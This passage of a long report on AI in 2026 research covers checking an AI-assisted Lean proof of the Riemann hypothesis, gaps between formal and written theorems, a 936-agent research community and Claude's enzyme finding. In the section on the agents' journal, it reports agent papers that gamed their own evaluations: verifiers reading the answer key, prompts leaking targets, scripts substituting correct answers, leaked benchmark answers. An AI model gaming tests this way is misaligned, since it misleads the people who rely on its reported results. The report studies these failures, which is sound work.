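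**Compiling** code of this size can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Within a day of Alpöge's release, dozens of people had compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

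Lean code can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. It might redefine the zeta function, add an extra axiom or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the Mathlib files used in the proof matched the official ones byte for byte.

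A bug in the kernel could allow a proof of a false statement. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in the number of such bugs found in 2026, partly because AI models had become good at looking for them. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked to. The usual defence is to check a proof with several kernels written by different programmers, since the kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

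Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran an independent set of checks and published the scripts. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all the checks had finished without errors by 21 November.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile the whole proof | All 175,187 modules compiled |
| List the axioms it depends on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
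| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | The kernel accepted all 175,187 |
| Run a second, independently written kernel, nanoda | No errors in 1,484,729 declarations |

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so they relied on software from the company whose model had helped write the proof. This would be a serious weakness in most fields, but here many other people ran the same checkers on the same file and compared the answers.

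### A few lines for people to read

Nobody read the 17 million lines. People needed to judge only the meaning of five theorem statements, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for related results. Rubinstein's record shows each statement exactly as it appears in Lean and explains why it matches what mathematicians mean.

People's part in checking the proof therefore consisted mostly of objective specification. The definition of success was short, public and older than the proof, and the experts who vetted it had not been trying to get this proof accepted. Once people trusted the definition, even a proof ten times as long would have needed more computing but hardly any more of their time.

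That small amount of reading depended on years of earlier work on Mathlib. Other famous statements use concepts that the library still lacks. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, which takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib just to state. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, because many possible mistakes in the definitions would have made it false.

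### When the formal statement is too easy

A successful proof is good protection against a statement that is accidentally false. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks correct but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would be discovered.

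A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will compile. Problem 124 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions is an example. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, choose some powers of each, use each power at most once, and add them up. The problem asks whether such sums reach every large enough whole number whenever the bases d₁, d₂, … satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1

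For 3, 4 and 7, the left side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1. If it does, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The three 1s give every total up to 3. Adding the 3 extends the range to 6, the 4 to 10, the 7 to 17 and the 9 to 26. A gap could open only if the next number, x, were more than one above the total so far. For each base d, the powers already used add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, so there is never a gap.

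In late 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved this version in Lean. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question, which excluded the 1s. The simple argument fails for that question because no sum equals 1. If all the bases are even, the sums are never odd, so the harder question also needs a condition about common factors. Lean correctly checked the proof, but the proof answered the easier question. Erdős's later wording is ambiguous about the 1s, so even a careful reader could have thought the formal statement matched his question.

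Sometimes the formal statement covers only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the whole paper.

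A formal proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes a paper about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, Lean's check can support the theorem without showing that the written argument is sound.

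Terence Tao and others have set up a public registry to make such problems easier to find. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that someone checking a Lean project has to confirm that the proofs pass, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statements mean the same as the informal ones. Software can do the first two checks, but comparing the meanings still requires someone who understands both the code and the mathematics.

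### Matrix multiplication and the missing division

OpenAI's matrix multiplication result of 24 November 2026 has a smaller mismatch. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, but cleverer methods need fewer. The *exponent*, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It must be at least 2 because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

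In October OpenAI released a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and outside mathematicians have since proved it in other ways. The November paper proves that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. It also sets a lower limit for arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of operations. However many additions a circuit uses to multiply matrices of this size, its multiplications and divisions together must number at least n^(9/4)/2. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is about 2.8 million.

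Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compares the paper with its formal statement. The Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and counts each as one unit. The paper's theorem also allows division. The formal claim is therefore weaker, because a proof that no method can beat 9/4 has fewer methods to rule out if none of them can divide.

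The gap matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems such as the real numbers, people can remove the divisions from a method without changing its exponent. But the Lean proof still does not include the exact minimum of n^(9/4)/2, so readers need an argument from outside it for that figure and for the exponent when a method may divide.

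Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the site rebuilt 592 modules behind a central part of the proof, and that two independent kernels accepted them. More kernels would not reveal the missing division, because each one checks only the statement it is given. Maier found the gap by reading the definitions, which were short enough for a person to follow.

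### A certain proof that nobody understands

Thompson's tone-detecting circuit also worked before anyone could explain it, but it could fail in conditions that nobody had tested. A theorem can't fail this way, because it holds in every case its statement covers. The main drawback of not understanding the Riemann proof is that people can't yet use its ideas.

Some of that work has begun. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition. The rewrite helps people who want to study the proof, but even the compact edition does not explain it.

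Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. The Lean code proves the theorem, but a reader who wants to follow the whole argument on paper would have to complete those proofs.

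Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed a larger joint effort, called a Polymath project after earlier public collaborations among many mathematicians. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, it has four goals: gather the checking and simplification in one place, write the proof out for human readers, work out how it relates to earlier papers, and explore the ideas it introduces. The checking may further increase confidence that the theorem is true, but most of the work is to explain the proof and make its ideas usable.

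Reading a proof can also reveal results that nobody asked for. As a step toward its matrix result, OpenAI's matrix paper proves a new lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians recognised the bound's importance after OpenAI had missed it. A proof assistant can confirm every step of a proof, but it does not pick out the steps that would interest researchers in another field.

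Some mathematicians also object to relying on any computer check. Benjamin Friedman, a researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief an appeal to authority, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In Friedman's view, people don't know that a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. This standard is reasonable for understanding a theorem but demanding for trusting it. Most mathematicians already rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read, and in this case anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

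A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems with the help of AI models.

### Who picks the problems

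Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through one problem he had cared about for most of his life. By contrast, OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine comparison that Torres cites.

OpenAI was testing a model on open research questions. *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that the model received about 4,000 questions and that each collected result took about three hours of computing on average. The collection, which OpenAI calls "raw research data", held 730 papers in 375 groups by late November, or roughly one group for every 11 questions.

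Here people delegated mostly the methods, since the model was given its questions. But it is hard to think much about each of 4,000 questions. At one hour each, choosing them would take a person 100 working weeks. A hard, open question can also be a good test of a model even if the answer would be of little use to anyone.

Many of the mathematicians' complaints are about what happened after the model answered. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, say which ideas are new and credit earlier work. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of neglecting these duties and of splitting 372 results into 719 documents. The company also listed itself as the author, so readers don't know which mathematicians were involved. Alpöge released a proof that is even harder to read, but he put his name to it and has promised to write it up properly.

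Volunteers have taken on some of the missing work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the papers, which they say can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Volunteers who explain OpenAI's results have less time for their own problems, so the release influences which problems people work on even though a machine did not choose the questions.

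In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) writes that people can't work out what they need to know if they lack crucial understanding. Someone who collects answers without explanations will therefore get worse at choosing the next question. If Cohn is right, people could keep the formal right to select problems but gradually lose the ability to do it well.

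*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a related view among mathematicians, that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding. The proxy worked when a person had to understand a problem to solve it. Mathematics has long given academic credit for new proofs, and Sanderson proposes also giving it for clear explanations that show why someone would think of each idea. This would reward the work that Cohn thinks people must do to ask good questions.

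OpenAI's choice of problems is easier to defend than its papers. The matrix multiplication exponent had been a central question for over 50 years, and Lech's conjecture for more than 60, so mathematicians had decided long ago that both mattered. Alpöge has praised the company's taste in problems. He also recognised one of the arguments in its results as related to Stepanov's method, which he was trying to adapt, so a large collection of answers can help someone who already knows what to look for.

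### Fields without a formal statement

Few other sciences could copy this arrangement. Lean shows that a statement follows from axioms, and no set of axioms implies that a robot has made a new compound or that a yeast gene produces a particular enzyme. A physicist could prove in Lean that a model of a battery predicts a long life. Experiments would still have to test whether real batteries behave like the model, with the same problems of indirect evidence that the A-Lab faced.

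Alignment research has a more basic difficulty, because nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. Researchers can prove theorems about simplified agents, but they would then have to judge whether a real system fits the assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think people may get this kind of judgement wrong. Software is an intermediate case. A proof assistant can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification for a large program may be long and can omit something users need, just as the formal version of Erdős's problem omitted a restriction.

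Other fields could still borrow the practice of having independent experts settle the exact statement of a claim before anyone has a result to defend. If chemists had agreed in advance on what counts as a new material, the A-Lab team could not have explained afterwards that "novel" meant new to its own prediction platform. The team would still have needed better evidence than an ordinary X-ray scan to show that a powder met the definition.

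## A community of 936 research agents and who chose its questions

Levent Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis himself, and Anthropic's researchers decided which alignment failures their agents would work on. In a larger experiment in the second half of 2026, people named the topics but let AI agents choose the questions. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed each other's work and shared their results.

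Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a company that runs a site for discussing research papers, led the study and released it on 19 November. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that the human operators set up the hardware, budgets and research topics. The rules required them to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. For 1.92 million of the figures in their studies, they also recorded which output file each one came from.

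Most of the experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check any result by running code. Limiting the work to such experiments made it unusually easy to verify, but also ruled out many questions before the agents had chosen any.

### Finding errors by running the code

The agents were good at checking whether a number was right. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours of posting them. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested.

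In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its AI referees normally read only the text of a paper. When they had to stop because the journal had run out of credit with its model provider, the agent that served as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

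- A program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it had to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

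The referees who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. The editor said these referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts are faulty, an objection from such a referee raises the chance that a draft is faulty from 50% to only about 52%.

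Their criticisms were still useful as leads. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The main conclusion was overturned in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms and 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones. An editor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed nearly a quarter of the overturned conclusions.

Agents built on the same models also shared blind spots. Torres describes two attempts to address this. MoltJournal, a server where agents submit and review papers, draws each review panel from different model families where possible. In a protein-design competition, one team made a separate agent the reviewer. The separate reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

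### Errors in what the numbers mean

The agents were much less reliable when they had to interpret a result. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 3 points in a test, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 8. The method may do nothing, or it may raise accuracy by 8 points. There is too little data to tell, so it is wrong to conclude that the method does not work, even though every number in the paper is correct.

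The agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, a provider refused thousands of requests because they arrived too quickly, and the agents plotted these refusals as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Recalculating a number from a saved file cannot catch this kind of mistake. Someone has to ask where the file's values came from and what else might explain them, as outside chemists did with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns.

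### Few new ideas

The agents' largest line of research was *continual learning*, training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the 125 core agent studies on this subject with 166 human-written papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| What the study did | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
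| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies found a problem in a test environment the agents had built, but proposed no solution. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because leading conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had filtered the agent studies for it. A second comparison avoided that problem by matching 202 agent studies with human preprints posted in the same months. Two judges scored the papers out of 10 without knowing who had written them. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance, while the agent studies scored 2.01 points higher on rigour and 2.08 higher on how well the strength of their claims matched their evidence.

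But both judges were Gemini models that read only the text. Ahmad and colleagues had themselves tested 21 set-ups in which a language model judged papers this way, and all 21 failed a simple check using text with scrambled words. The high mark for well-matched claims is also hard to reconcile with the agents' frequent misreading of null results, unless the human papers were worse. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that automated evaluators agree only weakly with experts about the quality of research ideas. Both comparisons indicate that the agents were less original, but neither is a good measure of the difference.

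The agents' overall lead in the blinded comparison came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human papers. The agents therefore did best where they had the least choice of question, since a replication takes its question from an earlier study.

The agents also made little use of one another's findings. Chains of citations were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Crowding is a reasonable way to improve a known method but a poor way to find a new question. People could reduce it by hiding the scores.

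Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents still need human guidance, but the experiment did not test what kind would help. Anthropic's experiment with 30 human research ideas suggests that advice on methods adds little once someone has set the problem, so any benefit would have to come from people choosing the problem.

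### How one sentence can set the subject

A smaller project shows how strongly a few words from a person can influence what agents choose. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that people usually keep for themselves: setting the research area, forming a specific question within it, and choosing which results to show. Fujimura set the area, let a coding agent form the question, and reported every run of the finished system so that no one chose which results to show.

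The agent wrote a list of candidate questions, scored them and picked one. During 13 development runs, Fujimura kept changing the instructions, including the sentence or two that described where to look.

| What the instructions asked for | What the candidate questions were about | The study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, with problems of the "AI era" welcome | AI or tools for AI agents, 9 of 16 | Edits that coding agents silently misapply |
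| Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | The behaviour of AI models or research practice, 16 of 19 | Whether supportive results make agents check less |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | Computer systems, 11 of 15 | Ranking documents in a search system |
| Societal problems that people can study with open data | Societal problems, 14 of 15 | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, in drinking water |

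These were not controlled experiments, because other instructions changed at the same time and the first two rows come from a different model than the last two. Fujimura also sorted the candidates into subjects himself. But the shift from computer systems to societal problems was almost complete, and it happened with the same model and computing environment.

The agent repeated itself when its instructions about where to look stayed the same. Two successive runs produced seven pairs of matching candidates, although neither run had access to the other. In the second run, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing, and it appeared to have taken these topics from those limits.

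Fujimura then told the agent to start from recent technologies and look for people in other fields who could now make a judgement that had been impossible before. The agent also had to discard questions whose answers followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. In the five runs of the finished system, it proposed 77 questions across nine fields of public concern. In each run, a second model criticised the best five questions, and its criticism changed how the chosen study made comparisons and measurements. A third model reran every first draft and found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed.

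So the agent's questions improved when a person gave it a better procedure for finding them. The procedure also contained many of that person's ideas about what makes a question worth asking, such as favoring questions whose answers would change someone's decision.

### Why different models suggest similar questions

Using several companies' models may not widen the choice of research questions much. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four providers the same scientific material and asked for hypotheses. In two fields of natural science, the hypotheses converged on similar ideas.

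Bisht and colleagues blame both the training data and what developers do afterwards. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and favour ideas that fit existing theory. Developers then train the models on people's preferences, which pushes the output toward familiar answers. In battery research, a model could propose variations on well-known families of electrolyte and ignore stranger ones.

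A critic agent can rank the model's suggestions better, but it chooses only among suggestions the model has already produced, so adding one does not solve the problem. Searching the literature is similarly limited because it cannot find failures that nobody published.

In a much larger test, Evans's team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 replied. Models that reason before they answer explored a wider range of ideas than those that do not. But no model proposed a null hypothesis, such as the idea that two things are unrelated, unless asked, while people did so more freely.

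The 936 agents, by contrast, reported many negative results. Only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis, and agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. The difference may be that an experiment can produce a null result without anyone looking for one.

### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

Topics may also narrow when people use AI only as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) compares the topics of papers that used AI with those of other papers. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

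Scientists who used AI published more papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar numbers, so each paper can be treated as a point in space, with related papers close together. For a batch of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, the *knowledge extent* is

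c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

KE = the largest distance between any pᵢ and c

Here c is the batch's average position, and KE is the distance from c to the farthest paper. Suppose four papers are on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 10. Their average is 4, and the farthest paper is 6 away, so KE is 6. Without the paper at 10, the average is 2 and KE falls to 2.

Hao and colleagues found that the median knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

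As the example shows, one unusual paper can change KE greatly. Taking the median over many batches reduces this problem. AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the gap, since two papers on different diseases may look more alike if both abstracts discuss neural networks.

The 4.63% is the difference in topic range between AI papers and other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics. AI papers are still too small a share of the total for their narrower range alone to have that effect.

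Individually, AI papers led to slightly more varied work than other papers did. The narrowing came from many scientists sharing the same starting points. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite each other, a pattern Hao and colleagues call "lonely crowds" around popular topics. Scientists in these crowds can duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

### Does AI cause the narrowing?

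Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those in fields with large datasets have more reason to. These fields might have been crowded even without AI. The study found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used, while the availability of data mattered a lot. This could mean that AI draws scientists toward data, or that plentiful data both attracts scientists and leads them to use AI.

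Most of the period also came before language models, when scientists used AI mainly to classify images or find patterns in measurements. James Evans reports a similar change in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, with ideas becoming narrower and claims of no effect much rarer after the release of ChatGPT. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and Evans worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

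One AI tool, AlphaFold, seems to have had the opposite effect. It predicts the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such shift so far in early drug development.

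AlphaFold is consistent with the explanation based on data, because it made neglected proteins easier to study by giving scientists usable information about them. AI may therefore narrow research when it is used only where data already exist, and widen it when it fills a gap in the data, though someone still has to decide which gap to fill.

### Poor questions and lost control

The operators of the 936 agents could read the studies, see that few were original, and change the topics or the budget. Because they could still redirect the work, the lack of new ideas mainly wasted money and lowered the quality of the research.

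Control is harder to keep when nobody can tell what the agents left out. A false result often leaves traces in the code or data that a checker can look for, but an unasked question leaves nothing to inspect. A person can notice that it is missing only if they know the field well enough to think of it without help.

Better agents would suggest better questions, but they would not necessarily give people more control. People would reject many of a poor system's suggestions and keep thinking about alternatives, but if the suggestions were nearly always good, rejecting them would start to seem like a waste of time, and people might stop looking for alternatives. The system might then be choosing the direction of the research, even though a person still approved every project.

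A battery laboratory that must choose between faster charging and cheaper manufacturing is deciding whose needs come first, and more knowledge of chemistry will not settle that. The argument that people lose nothing if a machine chooses research questions better than they would is therefore persuasive only when everyone agrees on what "better" means.

People don't always choose well either. The scientists in Evans's study favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued the probability of being right over novelty. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured also came from people's choices. Each scientist had good reasons to work where the data were, but nobody chose the combined effect or has to answer for it. A funder could look at a whole field and pay for work on neglected questions, which no single scientist can do.

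### Picking from a machine's list

Many laboratories will probably compromise by having a system propose questions and a person pick one. In Fujimura's runs, the person who wrote the instructions had far more influence on the subject than someone picking from the list would have had. In the run where the agent kept returning to storage and caching, none of its 15 candidates concerned a societal problem, so a person choosing from that list could not have directed the research to drinking water. Fujimura then rewrote the instructions about where to look, and in the next run 14 of the 15 candidates were about societal problems.

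The limit Bisht and colleagues describe for critic agents also applies to people here, because someone who only picks from a list can reorder the suggestions but cannot add to them. That person may still hold the title of principal investigator and sign the grant application, even though the system has made most of the decision.

People can also set the subject without meaning to. When Fujimura's instructions named future AI agents as the readers, this description of the audience in effect set the topic, and most of the candidates were about AI models or research practice. People who want to keep control of which problems are chosen therefore have to test the instructions, for example by changing a sentence and seeing how the list of candidates changes.

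Trust in the list makes this harder. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* warns that researchers may trust AI too much if they see it as an objective collaborator, free of human bias. It also describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each extra human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each extra AI essay did. A single AI essay could look good, and the sameness appeared only when someone compared many. A scientist who sees one list of ten sensible questions has the same problem, especially if other laboratories are getting almost the same list.

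Parts of Fujimura's procedure would also work for people. The agent had to write down the first three questions it thought of before it searched for others, and the critic saw the five best candidates without their scores or ranking. A scientist could write down a few questions before opening the machine's list, then read the list in random order with the scores hidden. This takes perhaps an hour for a project that may last months. It also records what the scientist would have asked without the machine, so colleagues can later see whether the scientist ever chose a question that was not on the machine's list.

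## Claude's enzyme system and who decides that a finding is new

Some research aims to notice things that nobody thought to ask about, so it can't start from a list of questions. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had done this kind of work in biology. People specified a type of enzyme, much as the operators of the 936 agents had assigned topics, and the Claude agents decided what was worth reporting. Within days, other biologists disputed whether the finding was new and whether it was a discovery at all.

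### Looking for oddities in DNA

The enzymes are *reverse transcriptases*, which make DNA copies of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that several of biology's most useful tools began as oddities in nature. *CRISPR*, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. Its repeats sit in a long row, or *array*, with short stored sequences that guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts.

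Databases now hold billions of protein sequences, too many for people to look through. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that biologists usually use software to find relatives of a known system and sort them by a fixed list of features. The software misses any unusual feature that isn't on the list, so even systematic surveys end with experts examining the results by hand. The team wanted to see whether language models could do some of that work.

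### From 200,000 enzyme clusters to 19 reports

The agents received one brief, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. It asked for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input:

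1. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases.
2. They scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work as partners to these enzymes.
3. They wrote 19 reports for people to read.

The system that Anthropic announced came from a side line of inquiry. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

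Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The system has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

Anthropic says its scientists were involved only in the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that the technical report also describes a second phase, in which its authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". It is therefore clearer that the agents worked independently during the 21.5-hour search than across the whole project.

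### An objective without a score

Other biology projects give an AI a goal that a laboratory can test, whereas no such test exists for whether a finding is "new and interesting". Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Biologists had already studied many of these targets, so the team could compare its results with published ones.

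Suppose someone tried to write one. An obvious candidate is rarity:

score = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that a statistical model of known DNA gives to a sequence. DNA has four letters, so the model can do no better than a 1 in 4 guess at each letter of a random sequence. Each letter then adds 2 to the score, and 200 random letters score about 400. Meaningless data would beat most real genes. ART's array would do badly, because a model that has seen one repeat can predict the next. A score for repetition would find the array, but it would also find the enormous number of repeats in nature that have no known use.

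ART stood out because its array sits next to a reverse transcriptase and a partner gene, and only someone who knows other systems would see why that combination is unusual. How interesting a finding is also depends on what is already known, so a second ART would be less surprising than the first.

The brief did not specify which candidates counted as interesting, so the agents used their own judgement. Their filter in effect became the objective. It also set the laboratory's next question, which is what ART does.

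A filter like this is hard to supervise because people mostly see what passes through it. Here they received about one report for every 10,000 enzyme clusters. The search used 215.6 million tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person more than five years of 40-hour weeks to read if they were all ordinary English.

The filter may also be biased. Yoon and colleagues trace the discovery partly to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. A model with such signals may be better at finding arrays than other oddities. CRISPR is so well known that the model's training text probably includes many papers about why repeats matter, which could strengthen this bias. The reviewing agents ran on the same model, so they may share these biases.

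People can test the filter by reading some of what it rejected. If one rejected candidate in 20 deserved a report, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such candidate about 95% of the time. But if only one in 1,000 did, the same sample would include one only about 6% of the time, and those rare candidates may matter most. People can also plant a few systems that biologists have worked out but not yet published, and see whether the agents report them.

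### Is the pattern real?

People who receive a report from an open-ended search need to know whether the pattern is real, whether it is new and whether it matters. Checking that it is real takes the least expertise, because anyone with the DNA sequence can run a short program that counts the repeats.

The sequence might be wrong, because the software that assembles genomes from fragments often has trouble with repetitive stretches. Anthropic's scientists therefore needed evidence from the laboratory, where people do all the physical work. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin adds that the same RNAs appear in published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, making up as much as 8% of all phage RNA 15 minutes after infection. That would be very hard to explain if the array were only an assembly error.

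| Claim about ART | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The array of repeats exists | Visible in the DNA sequence |
| The array produces distinct short RNAs | Laboratory tests and published infection data |
| The enzyme is active | Not shown |
| The enzyme works on these RNAs | Not shown |
| The system can edit genes | Not shown |
| The system does something useful for the phage | Function unknown |

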